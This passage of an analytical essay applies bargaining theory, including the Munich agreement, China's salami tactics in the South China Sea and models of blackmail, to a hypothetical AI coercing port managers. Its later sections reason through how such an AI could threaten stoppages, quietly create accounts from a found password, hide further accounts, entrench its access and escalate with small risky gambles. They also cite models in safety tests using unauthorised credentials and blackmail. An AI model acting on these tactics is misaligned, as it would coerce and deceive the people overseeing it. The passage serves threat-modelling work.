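Estimates of the gold vary. HistoryNet gives $28.3 million for the March occupation, or about 25 tonnes at the official price of $35 an ounce. Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* puts the loss over 1939 and 1940 at more than 45 tons. Some of this gold was in London. The Bank of England's own history records a request on 21 March 1939 to move about £5.6 million of it between two accounts. The Independent reports that the gold passed from the Czech national bank to the German one, and that about £4 million of it then went to banks in Belgium and Holland. These sums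 probably overlap, so adding them would overstate the total.

Munich therefore gave Germany fairly little that it could use at once against Britain or France, but it made the next gain easier. Czechoslovakia had armed a million men in September 1938, yet it could not defend its arsenals in March 1939, and Germany took its tanks and gold without a battle. A list of what changed hands in October 1938 thus understates the loss.

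### What Hitler wanted

A jump in power matters only if the side that gains it uses it. The defender in Fearon's model knows that the proposer wants everything, but the British did not know this about Hitler. After Germany took Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, wrote that Austria and the Sudetenland might be only the first step in an eastward expansion. He added that Britain should not rush to conclusions.

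*Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005) explains that Chamberlain still thought Hitler's aims were limited enough to satisfy through negotiation. This belief wasn't absurd, because many people in Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles had treated Germany unjustly after the First World War, and until Munich, Hitler could defend his gains on the principle that Germans should be free to live in a German state. The Sudetenland was the last gain that fitted this argument. It was consistent with both limited and unlimited aims, so it revealed little about which Hitler had.

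Powell reads the concessions of the 1930s as attempts to find out how much would satisfy Germany. In the usual theory of bargaining under uncertainty, learning this helps to prevent war, but here it made war more likely. The occupation of March 1939 convinced the British government that Hitler wanted more than it would ever grant, and made it more willing to fight. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told Chamberlain that he could see no way of accommodating a Germany that wanted to annex land in the east.

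Hitler seems to have seen Munich as a defeat. Record argues that he wanted a war to take all of Czechoslovakia, with the Sudeten Germans as a pretext, and that Chamberlain spoiled this plan by conceding the Sudetenland. On 27 September a British envoy, Horace Wilson, had told Hitler that Britain would feel obliged to support France if France fought for Czechoslovakia. Record thinks Hitler decided not to invade mainly because Britain and France might fight. This is hard to reconcile with Record's broader view that nobody could have deterred Hitler. Perhaps Britain and France could have delayed him for some months but not stopped him for good.

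Hitler apparently preferred a war against Czechoslovakia alone to the status quo, but not one against Britain and France as well. A firm joint refusal might therefore have kept the peace that autumn, though on different terms from those Chamberlain accepted at Munich.

The British also overestimated how much a war would harm them. Their intelligence estimated that Germany had 1,963 combat-ready fighters, bombers and dive bombers on the eve of the conference, when it actually had 1,194. Governments and publics feared that German bombers could wreck London and Paris within days of war breaking out, although Germany had designed its air force mainly to support its army. A mistake like this can make a defender yield even when it foresees the jump. In the numerical example, the defender gives up the forts if it believes that the harm it would suffer from a war is more than 3.4, rather than 1.

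### Whether the delay helped

A well-informed defender might also give up a fortress to gain time. If its strength is growing fast enough, it can accept a worse position now in return for a better army later. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that gaining time was Britain's main reason for appeasing Germany. Ripsman and Levy distinguish three aims of appeasement: settling grievances, freeing a state to face a greater threat, and putting off a war that the state expects anyway. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat, believed that Germany had moved ahead by 1936, and counted on rearmament to reverse this by the end of the decade. Barros, Imlay and colleagues published replies to the article in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (2009), so there is some dispute about it.

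This explanation leaves a puzzle, because if Britain was going to be stronger later, Germany had good reason to fight at once. In 1945 Hitler told his secretary, Martin Bormann, that September 1938 had been the most favourable moment for an attack. But he was losing the war when he said it, and he assumed that Britain and France would have stood aside in 1938.

Murray argues that the delay helped Germany far more than it helped Britain and France. In 1938 Germany had three armoured divisions, all with obsolete light tanks. A year later it had six, with its first medium tanks. In 1938 barely half of its combat aircraft were ready to fly, and its bombers would have had to reach Britain from bases in Germany. Its navy had three small battleships and a handful of submarines, none fully ready for combat.

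The German economy was also close to a crisis. Oil stocks had almost run out by the end of September, and a government defence committee reported that the tension could not have continued past 10 October without catastrophe. A year later Germany could draw on Czech stockpiles and Soviet supplies, neither of which would have been available in a war in 1938. Murray thinks economic trouble persuaded Hitler to occupy the rest of Czechoslovakia.

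Britain, meanwhile, made poor use of the time. It barely increased defence spending for six months after Munich. The cabinet ordered more fighters, but only by extending a two-year contract to three years. This did not speed up production, although factories were already building fighters faster than the contracts required. Chamberlain resisted a larger army budget until late February 1939. The navy did get permission to order armour plate from Czechoslovakia.

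This is also evidence against Ripsman and Levy, since a government that had given up an ally's defences to gain time might have been expected to hurry. But it isn't decisive, because their claim is about what British leaders intended, and leaders who meant to gain time could still have wasted it. Murray reports that Wilson, one of Chamberlain's chief advisers, argued against changes in defence policy in case they provoked Germany.

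Britain did gain modern fighters by waiting. It was just beginning to produce them in quantity in 1938, so even at an unchanged rate of production it would have many more by 1940. Record credits Chamberlain's government with an earlier decision to move money from bombers to fighters, which prepared the way for victory in the Battle of Britain. But Murray argues that Britain did not need this fighter defence in 1938, because the German air force could not yet have attacked it effectively.

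Murray's comparison of forces also leaves out public opinion. Record doubts that even Winston Churchill, as prime minister, could have taken Britain to war over the Sudetenland. After March 1939 the British and French publics were prepared to fight.

On land, where Germany defeated France in 1940, the evidence mostly favours Murray. It is less clear how a war in 1938 would have gone. HistoryNet predicts a quick German defeat, but assumes that Britain and France would have launched a full-scale attack on Germany's western defences. Murray, though a critic of appeasement, expects that the French would have attempted very little.

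### Conceding what belongs to someone else

In Fearon's model, a single defender owns the land, decides whether to give it up, and suffers the consequences. At Munich, Britain and France made the decision and avoided a war for themselves, while Czechoslovakia lost the forts.

In the numerical example, the defender gains at least 3.4 by fighting, before subtracting the 1 it loses from the war itself. Suppose an ally makes the decision instead, and would also lose 1 from a war but values the defender's territory only a quarter as much as the defender does. The ally would gain about 0.85 by fighting, which is less than it would lose, so it yields. It gives up the forts even if it foresees the jump in power and judges the other side's aims correctly. In this example, any ally that values the territory less than about 30 per cent as much as the defender does would do the same.

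Czechoslovakia could still have fought alone, as its generals wanted, but President Beneš decided against it because he feared that Hitler would slaughter the Czech nation in revenge. Losing its allies had already reduced the country's chances in a war before it gave up any land. Churchill believed that if the Czechs had fought, France would have been shamed into joining them.

Britain and France also lost from the concession, but later. By Murray's account, if Germany had attacked Czechoslovakia in 1938, it would have had only a handful of divisions left to face France. After March 1939 the Czechoslovak army no longer tied down any German troops, and its tanks were in German hands. In Murray's view, the most important question was what the strategic situation would be if Britain and France gave up Czechoslovakia and then had to fight Germany a year later. One minister, Oliver Stanley, asked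 this question, but so late that the military chiefs never finished a study, and the cabinet never discussed the question. An ally may therefore yield too easily because most of the loss falls on someone else and nobody has calculated the ally's own share.

The same division of roles could arise with an AI. Suppose several terminals in a port share one truck-booking system, and the AI threatens delays at only one of them. That terminal's managers could end the threat by giving the AI an administrator's account for the whole system. They would avoid the delays, but the other terminals could no longer take bookings without the AI, perhaps before they had even heard of the demand.

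It could also happen inside a single company. Powell describes a state whose ruling faction may start a war because victory would help it keep power, even though the country as a whole would be better off avoiding the war. The same conflict of interest can favour yielding. A manager who would lose their job over a week of late cargo, and who will have moved on before the AI makes its next demand, may grant a permission that the company's owners would have refused. This is an inference from a model of states, but it requires only that the people who respond to a threat do not always bear the consequences.

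### How far one case goes

People remember Munich because it ended so badly. A concession that satisfied the other side and led to nothing further would be much less famous. Munich therefore shows that a positional concession can lead to another demand in less than six months, but not how often this happens. American presidents have used Munich to argue for wars or military action in Korea, Vietnam, Kosovo and Iraq, but Record objects that most aggressor states have had limited territorial aims. DiMuccio (1998), in *The Study of Appeasement in International Relations*, complains that politicians, journalists and many scholars base their view of appeasement on the failure of the 1930s and ignore the wider research.

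The Munich case also can't settle why the concession was made. Misjudging Hitler, playing for time and being willing to give away somebody else's land would each have led to the same agreement, and the people who signed it may have had more than one reason. If Record is right that Hitler would have started a war sooner or later, a refusal at Munich would have changed the war's timing and odds but not prevented it.

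Munich is also an unusual case of salami tactics because the concession was so large. Hitler had to threaten a European war to get it, Czechoslovakia mobilised a million troops, and four heads of government met to discuss it. Nobody could have overlooked it, and Britain and France had at least two weeks to decide whether it was worth fighting over.

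## Small moves made without asking: the South China Sea

Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, and four governments signed the agreement that gave it to him. China gained Mischief Reef without asking for it, so the Philippines, which also claims the reef, had nothing to refuse. The reef is a ring of coral in the Spratly Islands, about 1,100 kilometres from the nearest Chinese province, and it used to be under water at high tide. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had built a few huts on stilts there. Today the reef has a runway more than two and a half kilometres long.

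### Who has to start the fight

As with any fait accompli, the defender had to make the next move. The Philippines could either remove the huts, which had people inside, or accept them, while China did not need to do anything.

Schelling explains this advantage with the "last clear chance" rule from accident law. Before a crash, there is often a period when only one driver can still prevent it, and that driver is to blame under the rule. Schelling thinks having the last chance is a weakness in strategy. If both sides want to avoid a collision, the side that has already arranged matters to its liking can leave the other to decide whether to crash. Someone who parks across a road, for example, can make other drivers stop without threatening them.

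A fait accompli also leaves the defender with a harder kind of threat to make. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from acting, from what he calls "compellence", which makes someone act. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting indefinitely. To compel, it has to move first and set a deadline, and it usually has to keep up the pressure until the other side gives way, so it must choose pressure that it can bear for that long itself. A threat meant to keep others off the reef is deterrent, but once the huts are standing, the Philippines needs a compellent threat to get them removed.

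Small trespasses, like those of Schelling's wading child, also weaken the commitment to respond to them. Schelling cites the "volunteers" whom Soviet-bloc countries sent into foreign conflicts. Their presence didn't quite oblige the West to respond, but when the West didn't, its promises looked weaker.

Schelling argues that a country which abandons one commitment discredits others that it still wants people to believe. Letting a trespass pass therefore harms the defender, even if the reef is worthless and the defender says so. Schelling suggests building a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If a country sometimes reacts strongly to a trivial intrusion, and nobody can predict when, small probes become less attractive, though some of the intrusions it punishes will be accidents.

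### What the defender weighs

Richard Maass built a small formal model of this in *Salami Tactics*. A state makes a move without asking and gains some influence, i, which its rival loses. The rival can accept the loss or retaliate.

If it accepts, it loses i, plus whatever further losses it fears will follow, xR. If it retaliates, it pays a cost r and has a chance v of reversing the move. If the reversal fails, it loses i and xR anyway. So accepting leaves the rival worse off by i + xR, while retaliating leaves it worse off, on average, by r + (1 − v)(i + xR). The rival does better to accept when

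r > v(i + xR)

The right-hand side is what the rival can expect to save by retaliating. Suppose retaliating would harm the rival by 10 and has an even chance of working, in which case it reverses a loss of 4 and prevents further losses. If the rival fears further losses of 6, retaliating saves 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 5 on average, which is less than 10, so the rival accepts the move. If it fears further losses of 20, retaliating saves 0.5 × (4 + 20) = 12, so it retaliates. The move is the same in both cases, and only the rival's expectations differ. With these numbers, the rival retaliates once it fears further losses of more than 16.

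Slicing works because the rival compares each move separately with what it would lose by retaliating. If the state made five such moves at once, the rival would lose 20 and fear losing another 6. Retaliating would then save the rival 13 and lose it 10, so it would retaliate. If the state makes the moves one at a time, and the rival's fear stays at 6, the rival doesn't retaliate against any of them.

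A rival may accept a move that is hard to undo even if it fears large further losses. If the state pours enough concrete to cut v from 0.5 to 0.2, the rival that fears losing another 20 saves only 4.8 by retaliating, so it now accepts the move.

The defender in Fearon's game will always give up a small enough slice, but Maass's rival may not. With r = 10 and v = 0.5, a rival who fears losing another 20 will retaliate over any move, however small. The models differ because Fearon's defender knows exactly how much power each slice transfers, and a tiny slice transfers very little. In Maass's model, xR is the rival's guess about the other side's plans, and a tiny trespass can reveal as much about those plans as a large one.

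In Maass's model, the rival also gains nothing from retaliating except a chance of reversing the move. Retaliation that hurts the other state without dislodging it does not deter its next move. The model therefore leaves out deterrence, Schelling's main reason for reacting to small things, and probably makes acceptance look somewhat more sensible than it is.

Maass uses this model to derive five conditions that make salami tactics attractive. His main example is the American annexation of Florida from Spain between 1810 and 1819.

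| Condition | How a state can bring it about | The United States in Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation would cost the rival a lot | Threaten to escalate, and call the area a core interest | Spain's empire was collapsing, and a war could have finished it |
| The rival probably couldn't reverse the move | Change the facts on the ground before the rival can react | In 1818 General Andrew Jackson took all but one of Spain's remaining forts |
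| The move itself is cheap | Rely on local sympathisers and private adventurers | President Madison sent one agent to West Florida, where rebels then seized the fort at Baton Rouge |
| The rival has little fear of further moves | Blame third parties, and claim lawful and limited aims | Madison blamed renegades, and offered to give up American claims in Texas |
| The state expects further gains | Look for openings that each success creates | Baton Rouge in 1810, Mobile in 1813, all Florida by 1819, and a request for part of Texas by 1825 |

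The last two conditions are hard to meet together. The tactic suits a state that wants a lot but can appear to want little, and each move makes that appearance harder to keep up.

The list leaves out the size of the move, which is odd for a theory about small moves. Maass eliminates size (i) when he combines the two sides' conditions, but it matters to both. The move has to be large enough to be worth making and small enough for the rival to tolerate.

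A state may also go ahead when it expects retaliation, if reversal is unlikely and the gain outweighs the punishment. Maass thinks Vladimir Putin made this calculation over Crimea in 2014. Putin probably expected sanctions, though perhaps not such expensive ones. By the end of 2015 Russia still held Crimea, though its prime minister put the cost of the sanctions at more than $100 billion.

Maass chose Florida and Russia because they fit the model closely, and he leaves cases where states didn't use salami tactics to later research. The two histories therefore show how the conditions can work together, but not whether they predict who will try the tactic.

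### How often states take land without asking

States gain territory much more often by seizing it than through threats. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which an openly declared threat got a state to cede territory. Maass rounds this ratio to about nine to one.

Altman (2015) finds in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 were in a "gray area", meaning an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. In such places, he finds, a fait accompli is more likely to produce a gain without a war. The Spratly Islands, which several governments claim in whole or in part, are a clear example of a gray area.

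These figures count gains and don't measure how often each tactic succeeds. States may win little territory by threats partly because they seldom try, and private threats might be missing from the records. Faits accomplis also go wrong. According to the Dickey Center's summary of Altman's new book, which covers 175 attempts at conquest up to 2024, miscalculated faits accomplis have started many of the wars since 1945.

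Not every slice is a step towards something bigger, either. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, find that the material or ethnic value of the land mostly fails to explain seizures since 1945. They argue that people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, often because of military officers' career incentives. A reef taken for that reason might not lead to further gains. We can tell whether a gain was a positional concession only by looking at what its owner did with it.

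### From huts to missiles

In 1995, China said that the huts it had built on Mischief Reef were shelters for fishermen. The last American forces had left their bases in the Philippines a little over two years earlier, and the Philippine navy was weak, so Manila protested and did little else. In 1998 and 1999, China replaced the huts with larger concrete buildings.

The next gain was Scarborough Shoal, a triangle of reefs and rocks around a lagoon, much closer to the main Philippine island of Luzon. In April 2012 a Philippine warship tried to arrest Chinese fishermen there, but Chinese patrol ships blocked it, and a stand-off began. The Philippines understood that American mediators had arranged for both sides to leave, though China denied agreeing to this. The Philippine ships left in June, and China has controlled access to the lagoon since.

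From late 2013, China built on the reefs it already occupied in the Spratlys, but not at Scarborough. Dredgers pumped sand and crushed coral onto seven of them, and by the end of 2015 they had made about 3,200 acres of new land, or 13 square kilometres. Mischief Reef became the largest of the new islands, at nearly 1,400 acres. Subi Reef had almost 1,000 acres and Fiery Cross Reef almost 700.

In September 2015 President Xi Jinping stood beside President Obama in Washington and said that China did not intend to militarise the islands. Maass's fourth condition calls for this kind of reassurance. The first aircraft landed on Fiery Cross in January 2016, and others landed on Subi and Mischief that July. By the end of the year satellite photographs showed anti-aircraft guns. In May 2018 American news reports, citing intelligence assessments, said that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft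 missiles on all three islands.

Some of these steps depended on earlier ones. China could build an island at Mischief Reef in 2015 because it had held the reef for twenty years. Coast guard ships and the fishing boats of China's maritime militia can now shelter and resupply in the island's harbour instead of sailing back to the mainland, so they can stay longer around reefs that China doesn't yet hold.

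The chance of reversing any of this also fell over time. In 1995 a few marines might have been able to dismantle the huts. In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled that Mischief Reef lay in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone and that China had built there unlawfully. By then, carrying out the ruling by force would have meant attacking a Chinese base. In Maass's terms, r had become enormous and v close to zero, so the Philippines' legal victory made little difference to the calculation.

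Some of China's later gains may owe more to its growing fleet than to the earlier slices, though the two causes are hard to separate. Its navy and coast guard grew very fast over the same years for reasons that had little to do with the reefs, and a bigger fleet would have increased China's power in the area anyway.

### A rusting ship in the way

At Second Thomas Shoal, close to Mischief Reef, the Philippines used China's own method. In 1999 it ran an old landing ship, the *Sierra Madre*, aground on the shoal and left a few marines aboard, and the ship is still there. It could hardly fight off an attack, but the United States is bound by treaty to defend the Philippines against an armed attack. China can't take the shoal without removing the ship and its crew, so China has the last clear chance to avoid a clash.

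China has responded with pressure below that threshold. Its coast guard began blocking supply boats in 2014 and later used water cannon and collisions. In June 2024, Chinese personnel with knives and axes boarded Philippine boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The next month the two governments reached a provisional arrangement for supply trips, and the *Sierra Madre* stayed where it was.

China sees this history differently. *Wu Shicun on why Beijing will not rule out Scarborough Shoal construction* (Chen, 2026) is a July 2026 interview with the founding president of China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies. Wu said that since 2023 the Philippines had deliberately entered the waters around Second Thomas Shoal to provoke China into using water cannon on camera. Each side regards itself as defending against the other's salami tactics.

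The standoff at the shoal suggests that a weak defender can hold a position for decades if it gets there first and makes itself awkward to remove. It also suggests that holding on is a burden, since the Philippines has to resupply a wreck indefinitely while China chooses when to interfere.

### Scarborough Shoal in 2026

The most active dispute in 2026 has been at Scarborough Shoal. *Occupational Risk?* (Sato, 2026) measures the Chinese coast guard's presence there in ship-days, where one ship present for one day counts as one. The total was 516 in 2024, 1,099 in 2025, and 933 in the first half of 2026 alone. Chinese ships now patrol a perimeter about 30 nautical miles from the shoal, with six to eight militia vessels closer in. The Philippines has also increased its patrols, to 43 ship-days a month, but China averages 156.

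No single month in this series looks like an invasion. Sato judges that the presence exceeds anything the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research group in Washington, has seen from China's coast guard in the South China Sea since it began regular ship tracking in 2019.

China has also been adding objects at the shoal. It declared a nature reserve there in September 2025 and installed two buoys in October. On 25 May 2026 a floating platform, six metres by six, appeared inside the lagoon. The Philippines protested. ABC News' *Philippines protests China's floating 'structure' on disputed South China Sea shoal* (2026) reported Philippine fears that China might be starting an island base, a reasonable worry given the fishermen's shelters of 1995. Chinese officials called the platform a temporary research facility. Observers quoted by Robles (2026), in *'Not a single inch'*, thought Beijing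 could be repeating an old tactic of using scientific work to prepare the way for a military presence.

The platform was gone by 17 June. This might count as a failed slice, since the Philippines had publicised the platform and promised to block any structure. But China may have finished with it, since a Chinese research expedition had ended at about the time the platform appeared. The buoys and several newer objects are still there. Sato notes that China has so far not crossed the two traditional red lines at Scarborough, which are putting up a permanent structure and reclaiming land. Those lines seem to have held fairly well, while China has kept making smaller gains that don't cross them.

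On 30 October 2026 China's military said it had carried out combat readiness patrols around Scarborough Shoal, describing them as a necessary countermeasure to Philippine violations of China's rights (AsiaOne, *China conducts combat readiness patrols around disputed shoal in South China Sea*, 2026). Fourteen years after the 2012 stand-off, China treats its control of the shoal as the status quo and Philippine visits as the provocation, which puts almost all the burden of escalation on the Philippines.

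The largest construction project is at Antelope Reef in the Paracel Islands. China has controlled all of the Paracels since 1974, though Vietnam also claims them. *China's Massive New Artificial Island In The South China Sea Emerges* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) reported in August that the reef, under water a year earlier, was now an island of 1,500 acres. That is nearly half the area of all seven Spratly islands together. Analysts expect it to form part of China's largest base in the area, and The Straits Times (*Chinese work gathering pace on Antelope Reef in South China Sea*, 2026) expects the runway to be finished by the middle of 2027.

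At Antelope Reef, China is turning a position it has held for half a century into a much stronger one, rather than taking a new slice from Vietnam. A side can therefore keep gaining from an old concession long after the other side has stopped thinking about it.

### When the defender can't see clearly

Fishermen's shelters and research platforms are useful partly because outsiders can't be sure what they are for. But *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows that this kind of uncertainty often hurts the side that is taking things.

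In Wolitzky's game, a claimant takes some share of a prize. A responder sees the amount taken only imprecisely, and either lets the claim stand or fights. If he fights, both get nothing. The claimant can overreach by taking so much that the responder would rather fight than accept it.

If the responder could see the claim perfectly, the claimant would take exactly as much as the responder would tolerate, and there would be no fight. When the responder's reading of the claim is blurred, always letting the claim stand would invite a bigger one, so he has to fight whenever the reading looks bad enough. The claimant still takes the most the responder would tolerate, but random errors in the reading now cause some of those claims to start a fight. In one version of the model, the claim stands only 38 per cent of the time when the typical error is as large as the whole prize, and 70 per cent of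 the time when the error is half that size.

The claimant's average gain falls by the same proportion. The responder does no worse than before, since it never did better than it would by fighting. Announcing that its claim is modest doesn't help the claimant, because a greedy claimant would make the same announcement.

When the two sides meet repeatedly, poor observation can help the claimant, depending on whether the claimant also sees the responder's reading.

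If it does, the two sides can have a line that both understand, and the responder fights whenever the reading crosses it. If he lets a crossing pass, both know that the line no longer means anything, and they fall into permanent conflict. The prospect of that conflict gives the responder a reason to fight over a bad reading and the claimant a reason to hold back. If both sides are patient and the reading is informative enough, such a line can protect nearly all of the responder's share.

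Now suppose only the responder sees the reading. If the claimant has left him something worth keeping, he will be tempted to ignore a bad reading, because the claimant can't tell that he saw it. That lets the claimant safely take more. Wolitzky proves that the claimant ends up taking everything the responder would tolerate, and that if both are patient, they may hardly ever fight.

This proof covers only strategies that depend on what both sides can see and on the responder's latest reading. Wolitzky leaves open whether more complicated strategies could restore deterrence. In a version closer to salami tactics, where a fight can never be called off once it has begun, the two sides almost certainly end up fighting eventually, whoever sees the readings, because a responder who became nearly certain not to fight would invite unlimited claims.

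How much of this applies to the South China Sea is debatable. Everyone could watch the dredgers by satellite, so the uncertainty was about China's purpose, and watching the dredgers didn't stop them. The danger of attacking a Chinese outpost probably explains better than any uncertainty why no one used force to stop China.

The result about shared readings fits the Philippines' policy of "assertive transparency", under which it films and publishes encounters with Chinese ships so that neither government can pretend they didn't happen. Wolitzky recommends similar openness to victims of hacking, who often keep quiet to avoid having to decide how to respond. The drawback is that everyone who sees a trespass can also see whether the defender reacted. Chinese patrols at Scarborough doubled between 2024 and 2025 while the Philippines was publishing its footage, though nobody can tell whether they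 would have grown even faster without the publicity.

### An AI that takes access without asking

In the ports example, the AI threatened delays to get an account on the truck-booking system. It might instead find a maintenance password in an old configuration file and use it to create an account. The managers would then have to notice the account, work out what it was for, and decide to delete it.

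Acting without asking has several advantages for the AI. A threat works only if the managers hear it, and they would learn from it what the AI wants and that it is willing to cause harm. In Maass's model, that raises xR, perhaps enough to make them resist a small demand they would otherwise have granted. A move that nobody notices raises no fear. If somebody notices, the AI has a better excuse than most governments. Companies' systems contain many forgotten accounts, so an unexpected one looks more like an engineer's mistake than the start of a campaign.

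But deleting an account is much easier than removing an island. Suppose the managers lose 0.5 by trying it, instead of 10, and it works nine times in ten. They should then do it whenever the access they have lost and the further losses they fear add up to more than about 0.56, which is almost always. So taking access quietly helps the AI mainly while nobody notices, or if it can use that time to make deletion harmful or difficult. It might route the day's bookings through the account, so that deleting it would stop the trucks, or create other accounts that the managers can't find. An AI might need only an afternoon to do this, whereas China needed about two years to build its islands.

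Getting caught could also hurt an AI more than it hurt China. The Philippines couldn't replace China with a different neighbour, but the ports may be able to replace their AI. Managers who found a hidden account that clearly wasn't a mistake would have reason to suspect others, and might be more alarmed than they would be by an open demand. An AI that expected good monitoring could therefore do better by asking politely.

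Wolitzky's result suggests another difficulty for the managers. If they monitor the AI secretly, they may let a small trespass go to avoid an inconvenient confrontation, and the AI would never know it had crossed a line. But if both sides know what the logs show, the AI learns from the managers' inaction that they won't enforce the limit. This matters much less if the managers can easily delete accounts, since they then have little reason to ignore a trespass.

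All of this is inference from how states behave, and Altman's nine-to-one ratio is for land, not access to computer systems. There is some evidence that an AI might take access, since AI models in safety tests have sometimes used credentials that nobody gave them. Whether they would do so as part of a longer sequence is a separate question.

An AI that already had the booking account could also threaten to stop every truck at the gate unless managers gave it something it couldn't take by itself, such as the authority to approve its own changes. Managers who watched only for threats might not see one until the AI had the access to carry it out.

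## Whether the same threat works again

If an AI threatens to stop the trucks in March and the port managers give in, it may want to use the same threat in June. In Fearon's game it can, because a refusal always leads to the same war with the same losses. A threat to stop a service is less dependable, because people who have given in once usually have time to reduce the threat before the next demand.

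### What a threat needs each time

The managers have to believe that the AI would stop the trucks, and words alone may not convince them. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, compiled 210 episodes in which one state demanded that another change something material and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied fully in half the cases where the challenger also mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, but in only 6 of the 48 where it did neither. Part of that gap may exist because states mobilise over the demands they care about most.

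An AI could demonstrate its threat by stopping the trucks for ten minutes. The managers would then know that it can stop the trucks, but their engineers would also have ten minutes of logs to study.

The AI must also prefer carrying out the threat to backing down. A stoppage doesn't have to hurt the port more than it hurts the AI, a common belief that Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, sets out to disprove. The AI's preference depends partly on what people can do to it afterwards. HSToday's *A 50-Year-Old Terrorist Innovation Is Still Creating Life-and-Death Dramas* points out that kidnappers with a hidden hostage could kill the hostage and disappear, while gunmen surrounded in a building could not. An AI that runs only on the port's computers is in much the same position as the surrounded gunmen.

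Schelling thought that every threat also needs an assurance that giving in will bring relief. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that coercion often fails because targets expect punishment even if they comply, and that strong states get their way only a third of the time. His cases are attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from building nuclear weapons. He argues that the more believable a state's threats are, the harder it is for others to believe that it will hold back if they comply.

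Repetition can make such an assurance more believable. If the managers comply in March and the trucks keep running, they have some reason to trust the same offer in June. But if they complied hoping that the March demand would be the last, they learn in June that they were wrong.

### How a threat wears out

A threat shows the target where it is weak. The target can then repair the weakness, find a substitute for whatever is at risk, or get rid of whoever made the threat. Governments responded to hostage-taking in some of these ways. HSToday reports that embassy takeovers declined as governments heavily fortified their embassies, and that kidnappings in Latin America declined as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often through brutal repression. Governments also became more resistant to hostage takers' demands over the same years, so it is hard to say how much refusing concessions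 contributed to the declines, though many people took them as proof that it works.

A repair is more worthwhile the more threats the target expects. Suppose a week without truck bookings would cost the port 10, so the AI can demand anything the managers value at less than 10. For 15, the port could install a second booking system that would cut the damage to 4. If the managers expect one more threat, the second system saves them at most 6, which is less than it costs. If they expect three more, it saves up to 18, and they should buy it. Repeated threats therefore give the port a reason to reduce the AI's leverage.

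Smaller demands would put this off. If the AI asks for only 5 each time, the second system saves the managers just 1 per threat, since the AI could still demand 4 with the system in place. They would have to expect more than 15 threats before it was worth buying. So thin slices make the threat last longer, besides making each demand easier to accept. (This sum treats every concession as one-off. If the concessions are positional, the managers lose more by waiting than these numbers suggest.)

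Repairs also take time, so a port that needs six months to install the second system could face several demands before that system is ready. An AI that learned of the purchase would have a reason to make its demands sooner, or to demand that the port cancel it. Getting rid of the AI might cause the stoppage that the managers have been making concessions to avoid.

How quickly a threat loses its force must also depend on how many weaknesses the AI can choose from, since a second booking system doesn't protect the cranes. But if the port does nothing after the first threat, and the people who remember how to schedule ships by hand retire, the same threat could be more frightening in five years than it is now.

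### Carrying out a threat a little at a time

Some threats can't be used again once they are carried out. A blackmailer who publishes a secret can no longer threaten to reveal it. An AI that threatens to reveal an affair, as some models have done in safety tests, has the same problem. If publishing would also hurt the blackmailer, it does better to keep quiet after a refusal, and a victim who realises this needn't give in.

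According to Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, a victim pays nothing if the blackmailer can inflict harm only a fixed number of times and suffers each time it does so, even if that number is greater than one. When only one use is left, the blackmailer has no later payments to protect by using it, so the victim ignores the threat. The use before that can't protect any payments either, since none will follow, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier use.

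The blackmailer does much better if it can divide the harm into pieces as small as it likes, or take an action that only risks the full harm. Schwarz and Sonin's example is the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat in London who fell out with the ambassador and refused to go home. D'Eon had letters about Louis XV's secret preparations to invade Britain, and demanded money and permission to stay. The French court found the demand ridiculous, because publishing the letters could have made d'Eon the most despised traitor in both France and Britain. D'Eon then published a pamphlet that contained scraps of the correspondence and hinted vaguely at more. France let d'Eon stay and paid an allowance.

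Suppose the AI would lose 10 if it stopped the whole port, because the managers would replace it, and that the concessions it can expect in future are worth 5. It would never stop the port just to punish a refusal, since it would lose 10 and gain nothing. But it might do something reckless that has a one-in-ten chance of causing a full stoppage. Its expected loss is then 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the managers start conceding again whenever nothing goes wrong, its expected gain is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. With these numbers, the gamble is worth taking as long as the risk of a full stoppage is below one in three.

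The managers concede because they expect the AI to gamble again if they refuse, and the AI gambles after a refusal because it expects them to stop conceding for good if it ever lets one pass. This depends on what each side expects of the other. With the same numbers, the managers could refuse every demand and the AI could leave them alone. In other possible outcomes, the blackmailer has to take a risk every few years even while the victim concedes, because it would otherwise lose its credibility.

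Delay is among the easiest harms to divide into small parts, since an AI could hold one ship for an hour and then two ships for a day. Schwarz and Sonin think divisibility is why a large conventional air force may win more concessions from weaker countries than nuclear weapons do. They think it is also why a manager who can impose small penalties gets more work out of an employee than one who can only fire people.

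However, the victim in their model can't use the time between threats to repair anything. Small doses of harm would give the port's staff time to make repairs, as well as practice. D'Eon ran a similar risk, since any hint might have led the English to try to steal the letters. The result on brinkmanship also assumes that payments don't change the balance of power, so it describes one-off concessions.

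Elsewhere in the paper, Schwarz and Sonin do let payments change the balance of power. They find that regular payments keep the peace better than one large sum, because a coercer can take a lump sum and attack anyway, but would lose its income if it attacked while collecting tribute. The Mongols controlled most of their empire with fairly small forces and modest, regular tributes. Regular payments can fail to keep the peace when tribute makes the receiver stronger. In one example, each increase in tribute raises what the receiver would get from a war by the same amount, and both sides dislike risk. No peaceful arrangement is possible in that example, because the payer would rather fight early than face ever larger payments.

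### Why strong coercers often fail

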